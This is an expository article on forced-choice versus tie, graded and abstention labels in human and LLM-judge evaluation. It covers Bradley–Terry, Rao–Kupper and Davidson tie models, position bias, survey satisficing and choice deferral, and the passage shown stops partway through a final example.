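# Forced-choice and indeterminate labels in human and model evaluation

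## What a forced-choice label records and what it can leave out

In a forced-choice format, the rater must select exactly one of the offered answers and cannot give a neutral answer or decline. Psychologists and market researchers have long used this format, and it has become a common way to collect opinions about what language models write. A person reads two replies and says which is better, or reads one reply and answers a yes-or-no question such as "Is this toxic?" Often the rater has a clear view, but sometimes the question is indeterminate, meaning that its wording, the criterion or the rater's own values do not single out one answer as correct. The rater must still choose, and the recorded label is identical to one given with confidence.

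### Rating tasks and what the labels are for

Two kinds of rating task are common. In single-output grading, a rater judges one reply for one property, such as toxicity or relevance. In pairwise comparison, a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and says which is better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats the two together.

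Evaluators use pairwise labels to rank models. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between replies from two models, turns the votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model. This statistical model gives each option a strength score and assumes that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Evaluators also use human labels to check LLM judges, which are large language models that score or compare outputs in place of human raters. They collect several human ratings per item, reduce them to a single "gold" label, usually by majority, and count how often the judge agrees with it. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which predicts which reply people will prefer, and then adjust a language model to score highly on it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides 40,476 comparisons for this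 purpose, made by more than 6,400 annotators.

### The answers on offer

Suppose a user asks how to cancel a gym membership. Reply A gives the steps in three lines. Reply B gives the same steps and adds a draft letter. Every format asks the rater "Which reply is better?", and the formats differ only in which answers the rater can give.

| Format | Answers on offer |
| --- | --- |
| Forced choice | "A" or "B" |
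| Tie allowed | "A", "B" or "About the same" |
| Graded preference | "A much better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better" or "B much better" |
| Response set | "A is better", "B is better": tick every answer you consider reasonable |
| Abstention allowed | "A", "B" or "I cannot judge this" |

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot replies written with and without access to their personal details, using a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. They chose the middle option in 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks. A forced choice would have recorded each of those 148 as a win for one side.

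The HelpSteer3 scale has six steps and no midpoint, plus an option for cases where neither response is valid. Its published data still contain zeros, which stand for "A equals B", although no annotator gave that rating. The zeros arise because Wang and colleagues average the three scores that agree best and round the result, so one rater's "slightly better" for A can cancel another's for B. They exclude the zeros when training reward models. Strength labels also differed by vendor. Annotators from one vendor mostly chose the firm "better" steps, while those from the other, who handled the multilingual items, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suspect the vendors' training, though easier prompts could also explain the difference.

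Guerdan and colleagues use a less familiar format, the response set, in which the rater selects every option that could reasonably apply. For a yes-or-no question, this lets the rater choose "both" as well as "yes" or "no". A "Maybe" button records the same information if the instructions tell raters to press it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

A judge that abstains on an item is usually not scored on it, so its accuracy describes only the items it answered. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports exact accuracy on one set of dialogues using 208 items for one judge and 202 for another, compared with 225 for the versions that return a score. To compare these figures fairly, readers need to know each judge's coverage, which is the share of items on which it gives a definite verdict.

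### What one answer can hide

A rater who sees no clear winner may be indifferent, with no reason to favour either option, or conflicted, with strong reasons on both sides and no settled way to weigh them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley. A rater would be indifferent about whether it hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but many people would be conflicted about whether it should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers. Almost any small consideration would settle the first choice, while adding one more stranger to the track would not settle the second.

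Their model keeps two tallies, s⁺ for the evidence for one option and s⁻ for the evidence for the other. The sum, r = s⁺ + s⁻, measures how much the person cares. The difference, κ = s⁺ − s⁻, measures how strongly the evidence favours one option. A person is indifferent when r is below some threshold, and in conflict when r is above the threshold but κ is small relative to r. For illustration, the tallies might be 0.02 and 0.01 for the bag and the sandwich, and 0.46 and 0.45 for the mother and the strangers. The difference is 0.01 in both cases, so a method that uses only the difference, such as Bradley–Terry, predicts the same nearly even odds for both.

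Sometimes the item or the instructions, rather than the rater, make a label hard to choose. An item is ambiguous when it lacks context that the answer depends on. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post with a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. A criterion is vague when the instructions leave a case open. The same paper gives the example of "Berlin decided", in which an annotator can label Berlin a place or an organisation unless the guidelines cover city names that stand for governments. Authors use different terms for these problems. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) use "ambiguity" only for unclear instructions and call missing information in the item "impossibility".

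A rater may also lack the knowledge to choose correctly even though a correct answer exists, as when someone who cannot read code has to say which of two programs works. A better-qualified rater solves this problem but doesn't make a vague criterion clearer. This is presumably why HelpSteer3 required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code.

Disagreement between raters who are each sure is a different matter. Two raters may both understand a joke but differ over whether it is demeaning because they hold different values, and a forced-choice label records each judgement faithfully. Carelessness is also different, since a tired rater can get a clear item wrong. Harvey and colleagues recommend retraining raters who make errors, improving unclear instructions, and repairing or discarding items that contain too little information. They warn against treating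 every low-agreement item as a mistake by the raters, a habit that has led some managers to reject, and so not pay for, large amounts of work on items that may have had no clear answer.

Asking the same person again helps to tell these cases apart, since someone who guessed is more likely to change their answer than someone with a firm view. Researchers seldom do this: Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot.

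### One hundred raters, split down the middle

Suppose a platform asks 100 people whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, yes or no. Fifty say yes and fifty no. At least three quite different groups could have produced that result.

| The 100 raters | Forced answers (yes–no) | Would accept "yes" | Would accept "no" | Same answer if asked again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 sure it is toxic, 50 sure it is not | 50–50 | 50 | 50 | nearly all |
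| All find both answers reasonable and pick at random | 50–50 | 100 | 100 | about half |
| None understands the slang, and all guess | 50–50 | unknown | unknown | about half |

A moderator who knew which group had answered would act differently in each case. If fifty raters firmly chose each side, they disagree about standards. Better wording won't settle that, so the moderator has to decide whose standard governs, perhaps after checking whether the people the reply targets are mostly on one side. If everyone finds both answers reasonable, it would help to tighten the rule or look up the missing context. If everyone guessed, the 100 votes contain no information about the reply, and the moderator needs raters who know the slang.

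The difference can change the decision. Guerdan and colleagues model a filter that suppresses a reply when the share of raters who accept "toxic" as an answer reaches a cutoff. At a 70% cutoff, the filter keeps the reply in the first case, where 50% accept the label, and suppresses it in the second, where all of them do. In both cases, 50% of the forced answers are "toxic". Response sets would not identify the third case, because a person who has no idea may well tick both boxes. The form also needs an "I cannot judge this" option.

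More raters would not help either. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that we cannot determine from A-or-B labels alone how often raters saw a tie. If the verdicts that weren't really ties divided evenly, the forced answers would come out 50–50 whether ties made up zero, 40% or 99% of all verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues prove a similar result for response sets.

In practice, raters usually split for several reasons at once. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of toxicity labelling, lists differences between raters, problems in the comments, unclear task descriptions and true randomness as reasons for disagreement. Several of these could affect the same comment.

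### When the rater is a model

LLM judges face the same forced questions, and they often break near-ties in a detectable way. Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt or on the screen. The standard test shows the judge the same pair twice, with the order swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders without the option of a tie. The least affected judge chose the same slot both times, reversing its verdict, on 24% of the pairs, and the most affected did so on 53%.

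Zhang and colleagues show why judging a pair of replies in both orders is enough to separate a judge's preference from its position bias, at least if the bias is constant. Let θ be the judge's preference for a given reply and β its bias towards the first slot. The log-odds in favour of that reply are 2θ + 2β when it comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Adding the two cancels the bias, and subtracting them cancels the preference. The favoured reply therefore changes with the order only when |β| > |θ|, meaning that the bias is stronger than the preference. Accuracy results in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) fit this account. Four judges matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it changed, which is about chance.

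Stronger models show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each of 21 judges deviated from choosing the first slot half the time. The deviations ranged from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points, with reasoning models and the leading commercial models at the low end. This measure can understate bias compared with a count of reversals, because a judge's preferences for the first slot on some pairs and the second on others can cancel out.

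### Extracting preferences or manufacturing them

Defenders of forced choice hold that people and models often have a weak lean they won't volunteer, and that a neutral option lets them avoid working it out. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) offers good evidence for the weak lean. A judge that scored replies one at a time used only about 20 distinct values, so 67% of pairs tied. When the judge compared replies directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and its pick was right 66.3% of the time even when the replies differed little in quality, so it had information that its tied scores did not show. But the test assumed that each pair had a true order, so it cannot show what forcing a choice does when there is none.

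Some evidence also supports the worry about dodging. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models an incomplete list of comparisons and asked whether one item ranked above another. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise the questions that had no answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose it even when the answer followed from the list.

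Critics reply that a forced answer can create a preference that didn't exist. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their values, each gave one of those answers at least 48.2% of the time, and some did so every time. The study concludes that forced comparisons often mask uncertainty or indifference. A critic of neutral buttons could instead read a rate of 100% as dodging, and the rate alone doesn't show which reading is right. Human ties look more informative. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties on Chatbot Arena are most frequent between models that are close in strength (the correlation between tie rate and margin is −0.575), which would be unlikely if voters pressed "tie" out of laziness.

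Much of the dispute is about what produces the answer when the rater has no clear view. If indecision is only noise around a real preference, combining many forced answers can reveal that preference. Someone who slightly prefers A might pick it 55 times in 100, and a tie button would lose that information. Flanigan and Si show that forced comparisons are justified in exactly this case, where a single score difference captures all of a person's reasons. If the rater is conflicted and falls back on a habit, such as choosing the first option or the longer reply, more data give a more precise estimate of the habit. Both probably happen. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgements after three days, they chose the same side for 34 of 46 replies they had called much better and for 17 of 29 they had called slightly better. Slight preferences therefore seem to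 contain some signal and a lot of noise, though with samples this small the difference between the two groups could be chance.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. Statistical theory can establish what anyone could recover from A-or-B data, however many raters there are. Experiments that force some people to choose and let others decline can show whether forcing shifts the balance between the options or only adds noise. Tests of LLM judges allow tighter control, since a researcher can give one judge the same pair in both orders, with and without a tie option. Experiments on a model's own preferences can show how much its answers depend on the format, but little about which format is right, because there is no correct answer to check against. Arena records contain real votes, including ties, but they are better evidence of when people call a draw than of why. Training experiments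 can test whether keeping the ties yields a better model. Benchmark scores show whether a scoring rule rewards a model for guessing when it could have declined to answer.

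## Statistical models of binary choices and ties

The statistical defence of forced choice is that many crude answers can combine into a fine-grained measurement. If reply A wins 60% of several hundred forced votes against reply B, the win rate measures how much better A is, as long as raters pick the weaker reply more often when the two are close in quality.

### What a win rate measures

The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact. If s_A and s_B are the scores of the two replies, then

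P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Solving the formula for the gap in scores gives the natural logarithm of the odds, which are A's wins divided by its losses. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 and a gap of about 0.41. At 75% the gap is 1.10, and at 50% it is zero. Near-indifference therefore appears in the data as a win rate near 50%, even if no one records a tie.

The gaps also add up. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the gap between A and C is 0.81, so A should beat C in about 69% of comparisons, even if no rater sees that pair. This lets an evaluator rank many models without comparing every pair.

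The method works only because raters are inconsistent. A rater who always noticed that A had one fewer typo would choose A every time, and the formula would convert this trivial preference into an enormous gap. When the votes come from different people, a rate of 60% can also mean that 60 people in 100 firmly prefer A. A precise estimate also requires many votes. After 100 votes, the 95% range around a gap of 0.41 runs from roughly 0 to 0.8.

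### Two explanations of a tie

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace its two standard extensions to different ideas about the rater. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that raters cannot detect small differences. In their model, the rater perceives the true difference between two items plus random error, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold η in either direction.

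Davidson (1970) started from Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two answers don't depend on which other answers are available. Adding a tie option therefore lowers the probabilities of choosing A and B by the same proportion. Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which makes ties most likely when A and B are equally strong.

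The formulas are simpler with strengths than with scores. Let a = e^(s_A) and b = e^(s_B), so that Bradley–Terry gives A a win probability of a/(a + b). In the notation of Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, the extensions are:

| Outcome | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wins | a / (a + νb) | a / (a + b + ν√(ab)) |
| Tie | (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(νa + b)) | ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)) |
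| B wins | b / (νa + b) | b / (a + b + ν√(ab)) |

The tie parameter ν controls how common ties are. In Rao–Kupper it equals e^η, and ties vanish at ν = 1. In Davidson they vanish at ν = 0. (Chen and colleagues put an extra 2 in front of Davidson's ν, so their values are half of those used here.)

If replies A and B have strengths of 4 and 1, Davidson's model with ν = 1 gives A a win, tie and loss with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The Rao–Kupper model with ν = 2 gives 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9. These settings are comparable because under both, two equally strong replies would tie a third of the time.

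Without a tie button, A should win 4/5 of the votes under both models, which matches the true odds of 4. Under Rao–Kupper, the votes that had been ties split 60–40 in A's favour, so forcing a choice reveals a slight preference. It also removes the effect of differences in caution between raters. A rater with the same view of the replies but a higher threshold, say ν = 4, would call a tie 44% of the time, and their remaining votes would favour A by 8.5 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. If both raters have to choose, both favour A by 4 to 1.

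All of this assumes that a rater without a tie button picks the reply they lean towards. If the rater flips a coin for ties instead, A gets half of them and the odds fall to 2.5 under Davidson and 3.5 under Rao–Kupper. A rater who settles ties by picking the first reply produces the same averages if the evaluator randomises the order. Randomising doesn't cancel a preference for length. If the rater settles ties by picking the longer reply and A is always longer, A gets every tie and the odds rise to 6 under Davidson and 8 under Rao–Kupper.

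### Dropping, halving or modelling the ties

An evaluator whose raters had a tie button can drop the ties, count each as half a win for each side, or fit one of the two models. With the probabilities above, dropping ties gives a win-to-loss ratio of 4 (4/7 to 1/7) under Davidson and 6 (2/3 to 1/9) under Rao–Kupper. Counting ties as half-wins gives 2.5 (5/7 to 2/7) and 3.5 (7/9 to 2/9). Fitting a model recovers the true odds only if the model is the right one.

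| Treatment of ties | Odds if ties arise as in Davidson | Odds if ties arise as in Rao–Kupper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 4 | 6 |
| Count each as half a win for both sides | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Fit the Davidson model | 4 | 6 |
| Fit the Rao–Kupper model | 2.8 | 4 |

Dropping ties is harmless if the tie button takes votes from both sides in proportion, because the remaining votes are then a fair sample. But if raters press it when they see little difference, the remaining votes come from comparisons in which the difference looked large, so they exaggerate the gap.

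One pair of replies cannot show which account is right, because each model has two adjustable numbers, the strength ratio and ν, and can fit the two independent percentages in the data perfectly. Adding a third reply helps because the models then predict different patterns. If the strengths are 16, 4 and 1 and ties are dropped, Davidson gives odds of 4 for each neighbouring pair and 4 × 4 = 16 for the outer pair. Rao–Kupper gives odds of 6 for each neighbouring pair, but about 29 for the outer pair instead of 6 × 6 = 36. An evaluator with enough votes could check which pattern holds.

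Counting ties as half-wins distorts the gaps between scores more than the ranking. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that when every option meets every other equally often, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as a points table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. Elo, the rating system best known from chess, also counts draws as half-wins. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, showed that this practice implicitly assumes a model equivalent to Davidson's with ν = 2, in which equal players draw half of their games. When ν = 2, half-wins halve every gap in scores, which preserves their relative spacing. At other tie rates, the shrinkage depends on the gap. With ν = 1, it is about a third for nearly equal options and approaches a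 half for very unequal ones.

Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, objects to how Davidson's model treats draws. If one player beats another 48–24 with no draws, the model estimates a strength ratio of 2. If the first player instead wins 32 games, loses 8 and draws 32, the score is still 48–24 with draws as half-points, but the estimated ratio rises to 4. Edwards finds this undesirable because many draws suggest that the players are of similar strength. He proposes estimating the strengths first, then holding them fixed while estimating how readily the players draw.

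His objection is persuasive for chess, but less so for chatbots, where many ties may reflect the prompt. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts ask for simple sums that both models get right, and A wins 8 of the 10 hard ones. Dropping the ties gives A odds of 4 to 1, which describes its advantage on the hard prompts. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives 53–47, or odds of about 1.1 to 1, which describes its advantage across all the prompts. A buyer who needs a model for hard problems should use the first figure, but one whose users mostly ask for sums should not pay much extra for A.

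Real data don't clearly favour one treatment of ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's model with three simple policies: dropping ties, counting each tie as half a win for each side, and counting it as a full win for each side. Davidson's model did worst, though the comparison isn't quite fair, since each simple policy changes the data that the model has to fit. On Chatbot Arena votes, Ameli and colleagues found that the original Rao–Kupper and Davidson models reproduced ties with errors of more than 10%. Both models use a single ν for every pair, and letting it vary between pairs cut the errors about a hundredfold.

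### When one person has several priorities

The models so far assume that each rater has a single, possibly imprecise, score for each option. Flanigan and Si drop this assumption. They imagine asking someone how an automated rule should make a decision, for example which patient should receive a kidney. The person has several priorities, such as saving the most years of life or favouring parents of young children. Each priority adds evidence to one of the model's two tallies according to its weight.

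They prove that this richer model reduces to Bradley–Terry and its relatives under two conditions, which together fully justify forced comparisons. First, each priority's assessment of a case must not depend on what the rule does in other cases. Second, the thresholds for indifference and conflict must both be zero, so that the rater is never undecided.

The first condition fails for some ordinary ideas of fairness. Suppose a rule must give out two identical goods, and an egalitarian wants Ana and Ben to have one each. Asked whether Ana should get the first, the egalitarian would say yes if Ben gets the second and no if Ana does. These two considerations cancel, so forced answers don't reflect the person's egalitarianism, however many are collected. If the person puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on Ana, who is family, the answers reflect only the 10%. A learner then recommends giving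 Ana both goods, which loses 0.85 of the person's utility, while the worst possible rule would lose 0.90.

Relaxing the second condition allows for conflict and indifference. Conflict works much like Rao–Kupper's threshold, except that the threshold grows with the total evidence on both sides. If the threshold is 25% of the total, a difference of 0.10 settles a question when the total is 0.30 (threshold 0.075) but leaves the person conflicted when the total is 0.90 (threshold 0.225). If raters of chatbots behave this way, ties would depend on the total evidence as well as on how close the replies are, which could be one reason a single ν fits so poorly.

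Some evidence suggests that people do struggle to decide. Flanigan and Si coded 20 interviews from an earlier study in which each participant talked through three kidney-allocation choices. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interviews. In 8 interviews, these signs appeared on at least two of the three choices. One participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

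### What forced answers cost in simulations

To measure the harm from forced choices, Flanigan and Si simulated people who must choose even when they are undecided. In each case, a rule must select one of five candidates, each described by five features. A learning algorithm tries to recover the weight the simulated person puts on each feature by asking which of two candidates should win. It picks informative questions and interprets the answers using the Bradley–Terry model. Both thresholds are 0.25, so a person who isn't indifferent still feels conflicted unless one side has at least 62.5% of the evidence.

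When undecided people followed their lean with the expected noise, the algorithm recovered the weights almost perfectly. The paper then tested three other ways of settling an undecided case, each with 40 sets of true weights. The table gives each loss as a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices.

| How the person settles an undecided case | Loss on a typical decision | Loss on the worst decision |
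| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The typical losses are small, even if people flip coins, so forced choice does little harm when an evaluator only needs decisions that are sensible on average. Errors in the weights are larger, at 14–24% of the maximum possible. Coin flips caused no systematic error in the weights, but the other two habits did. Following the top priority inflated its weight in 38 of 40 runs, and favouring similar candidates pulled the weights towards the person's own features in 35 of 40. These biases are a concern for anyone who reads the weights as a statement of what the person values or who will apply the rule to unusual cases.

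Letting people report indecision removed the need to guess and sped up learning. For example, suppose a person puts weight w on saving lives and 1 − w on protecting family, and a question sets one against the other. From a noiseless forced answer, the algorithm learns only whether w is above or below 0.5, which leaves half of the range. With a conflict threshold of 25%, the answer "I can't decide" places w between 0.375 and 0.625, which leaves a quarter of the range. A decisive answer is also more informative than a forced one, because it places w above 0.625 or below 0.375.

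In the simulations with both thresholds at 0.4, the algorithm that used reports of indecision brought the total error in the weights below 0.05 (out of a possible 2) after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, the error was still 0.16 with forced answers and ideal noise, and 0.34 when the algorithm discarded undecided answers. Using the reports also improved decisions. After 25 questions, the typical loss was 0.03% with reports, 1.2% with forced answers and ideal noise, and 1.8% with undecided answers discarded.

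Separate buttons for conflict and indifference did barely better than a single "undecided" button. A single button makes a form simpler to design, although the distinction may still matter for deciding what to do next. Forced choice did best only at the highest thresholds, when people were undecided about almost everything. Even then, it did best only if people reliably chose the option they leaned toward, which is least plausible when they are so undecided.

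The size of the saving depends on favourable assumptions. The simulated people report indecision accurately, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the undecided button to avoid effort. The algorithm also chooses its own questions, so it can target cases near the point of balance, where an undecided answer is most useful. The saving would probably be smaller if the questions were drawn at random.

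### Is it best to discard ties?

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* discards ties throughout and describes this as a best-case analysis, because ties do not favour either option and keeping them can only reduce the information per judgement. This appears to conflict with Rao and Kupper's view, in a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, that a model without ties wastes the information in the "no-preference class".

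The paper covers only whether an evaluator can tell that one model beats another. If model A wins a share p of the decisive votes and δ = p − 0.5, about 2.63/δ² decisive votes give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A true win rate of 60% requires about 263 decisive votes, and 55% requires about 1,050.

Ties have little effect on the strength of the evidence that raters prefer one option to the other. Suppose 100 votes divide into 48 for A, 32 for B and 20 ties, so A leads by 16. If raters had no preference, chance would typically produce a lead of about √80, or 8.9, because only the 80 decisive votes affect the lead. A's lead is 1.8 times that. Counting each tie as half a win for each option changes the score to 58–42, but A's lead is still 16 and the typical chance lead is still 8.9, so the evidence is equally strong.

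The evidence looks weaker only if the evaluator treats 58–42 as 100 whole votes. The paper's own robustness check seems to do this. Counting ties as half-wins reduces its tenth-percentile margin from 0.133 to 0.105, and the paper raises the required number of votes from 186 to 300, as the formula for whole votes would. Keeping ties therefore neither helps nor hurts when detecting a direction.

Raters take time over ties too, so the budget should count every vote collected. Suppose A would win 60% of forced votes from raters who follow their lean. Applying the paper's formula to the two tie models, with ν set as before, gives these totals for a 90% chance of detection:

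| Format and behaviour | Votes needed under Davidson | Votes needed under Rao–Kupper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice, raters follow their lean | 263 | 263 |
| Tie button, ties discarded | 392 | 224 |
| Forced choice, raters flip a coin instead of calling a tie | 584 | 330 |

Under the Rao–Kupper model, a tie button reduces the number of votes needed to detect A's lead, even if the evaluator discards the ties. Without the button, those votes would have split only 53–47, so removing them raises A's share from 60% to 63%, which more than makes up for the smaller sample. Under the Davidson model, discarding ties loses useful votes, so forced choice is better if raters pick the option they lean toward. If they pick at random instead, forced choice is the worst format under both models.

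This calculation concerns one pair and one unknown, the direction of the difference. Flanigan and Si's algorithm has to find five weights from many different questions, and a tie helps by showing which combinations of reasons balance. Discarding ties removes the questions near the point of balance, so the remaining answers are no longer a fair sample. Flanigan and Si also count every question toward the budget, whereas the formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* counts only decisive votes.

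Ties also matter for a single pair when the evaluator wants to know how large the difference is or whether it is worth acting on. Suppose model A beats model B by 625 votes to 375 with no ties, while model C beats model D by 5 votes to 3 with 992 ties. Without the ties, both winners have a win rate of 62.5%. By the formula, each comparison needs about 170 decisive votes, so the first has enough and the second is underpowered. But the 992 ties already show that raters almost never see a difference between C and D, so the cheaper model is probably good enough.

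## Experiments on people who are allowed not to choose

Psychologists, survey researchers and economists have allowed some people not to choose, for example by giving them an "equal" button or letting them postpone the decision, and studied what changes. They wanted to find out whether undecided people follow a slight lean, guess or fall back on a habit when they have to answer.

### "Equal" as an answer in perception experiments

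In a comparison task, an observer compares two stimuli and reports which is stronger, such as which of two lights is brighter. Gustav Fechner, who founded this kind of research in the nineteenth century, also let observers say they could not tell, and most early researchers did the same. According to *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017), this three-answer format fell out of use when signal detection theory arrived. The theory separates how well an observer perceives a difference from how much evidence the observer wants before giving a particular answer. The usual argument for two-alternative forced choice, in which observers pick one stimulus and guess if unsure, is that it removes the effect of differences in caution, as it does in the Rao–Kupper model.

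García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reply that guessing adds a distortion of its own. They also argue that the theory contradicts itself, since its standard model of forced choice assumes that observers always perceive one stimulus as at least slightly stronger, while in its standard model of same-or-different tasks, stimuli that differ only slightly seem the same. Researchers who use forced choice evidently accept the second assumption, since many tell observers to guess when the stimuli seem equal.

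Their own model has a zone of indecision like Rao and Kupper's. The observer is undecided when D, the strength of the second sensation minus the strength of the first, falls between two boundaries. Suppose the boundaries are −1.5 and 1.5, each sensation varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and one stimulus is stronger by 1 unit on average. The observer then identifies the stronger stimulus on 36% of trials, picks the weaker one on 4% and is undecided on 60%. If the observer has to choose, the score depends on how they answer on the undecided trials.

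| How the observer settles undecided trials | Correct when the stronger stimulus is second | Correct when it is first | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the sign of D | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Flips a coin | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Always answers "second" | 96% | 36% | 66% |

Showing both orders equally often cancels the effect of a habit of answering "second", but it does not recover the information lost when the observer guessed. A researcher who assumed that the observer always followed the sign of D would infer a difference of 0.59 units from an average of 66%, when the true difference is 1.

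García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana report that the three-answer format gave more accurate estimates in simulations. Simulations can show how much guessing would reduce accuracy, but finding out how often people guess blindly requires real observers. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* describes an experiment that gives some evidence on this. Observers judged whether the middle one of three blobs lay above or below the line through the outer two. In one condition they guessed as usual when unsure, and in the other they answered "up" whenever they were unsure. The "up" rule shifted the curve that relates answers to the blob's position but did not detectably change its slope.

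Guessing at random when unsure would flatten the curve by pulling answers towards 50–50 over a range of positions, whereas following a fixed rule would only shift it sideways. Similar slopes therefore suggest that observers who guessed "as usual" were not guessing at random. They may have followed a slight inclination towards one answer, as defenders of forced choice expect, or always guessed in the same direction. They may also have guessed at random but been unsure too rarely for the flattening to be detected.

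### Survey respondents who can say "don't know"

The best human evidence for leaving out a neutral option comes from surveys. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick wrote that to answer carefully, respondents must interpret the question, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement and match it to one of the answers on offer. People who find this too much work may satisfice, or settle for a good enough answer. Some go through the steps carelessly and take the first acceptable answer. Others skip the search and the judgement, which a "don't know" option makes easy. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the question is hard and when the respondent has less ability or motivation.

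On this account, the "no opinion" option attracts people who have no opinion and also people who have one but would need some effort to work it out. Krosnick and colleagues tested the idea in 2002 with nine experiments in three household surveys. People with less education chose the option more often, and respondents in general chose it more often late in the interview. According to *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), the option reduced the effective sample size and statistical power without improving the quality of the answers. The paper adds that the interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone, and that the conclusion has since become conventional wisdom.

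One measure of answer quality was consistency over time. If the people who lost their "no opinion" option had merely guessed, the forced answers should have been less stable, but Krosnick and colleagues did not find this. However, guessing by a minority might lower consistency only slightly. Suppose 20% of respondents have no opinion and guess, repeating a yes-or-no answer half the time, while the others repeat theirs 80% of the time. The overall rate then falls only from 80% to 74%, and a study would need about 1,030 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting that drop. The absence of a drop is therefore good evidence against widespread guessing, but weaker evidence against guessing by a minority.

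*Estimating public opinion from surveys* accepts that some respondents satisfice, but reassesses whether that is the main effect of offering a no-opinion option. The finding about education may have another explanation, since people with less schooling may also know less about the policies and really have no view. The effect of question position is harder to explain this way, because moving a question to the end of an interview doesn't remove anyone's opinion.

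Removing the "don't know" option doesn't make a tired respondent think. Someone who wants to finish quickly can pick the first answer or tick the same box on every question, both forms of satisficing in Krosnick's theory. When the option is available, the researcher can at least count the people who chose it.

### Which products lose buyers when people may decline

Declining to choose is normal in a shop. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopaedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and went home with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop, but a forced-choice study would have made him pick one of the two and recorded that as his choice.

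This would do little harm if the undecided buyers came from every product in proportion, as Davidson's model assumes for ties. But in 2003 Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson compared consumer choices with and without a "no choice" option, and found that some kinds of product lose more buyers than others when the option is offered.

When people must choose between a cheap basic camera, an expensive advanced one and one in between, many take the middle one as a compromise, partly because it is easy to justify. Dhar and Simonson found that this tendency weakened when people could decline to choose. Products that were average on every feature also lost share. For illustration, suppose 100 people who must choose split 30–40–30. If 20 of them would rather not buy, including 16 who picked the middle camera and 2 who picked each of the others, letting them decline changes the split to 28–24–28 and makes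 the middle camera the least popular.

Another well-known effect grew stronger when people could decline to choose. Adding a camera that is clearly worse than camera A, but not clearly worse than camera B, tends to raise A's share. People who notice that A is better than another camera have a reason to buy it, so they are less likely to leave without buying. Those who do leave are disproportionately people who would otherwise have chosen a different camera. Forced choice therefore understated this effect and overstated the appeal of the middle option.

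### The small-bonus test

Someone who declines to choose may be indifferent or unable to decide. Economists call the second case incomplete preferences, since the person's ranking leaves some pairs unranked. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains why standard methods miss this case. If we assume preferences are complete, a person who takes x when y is available must like x at least as much as y. Without that assumption, the same choice might only mean that the person had to take something.

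A small bonus can separate the two cases. Suppose someone cannot choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea.

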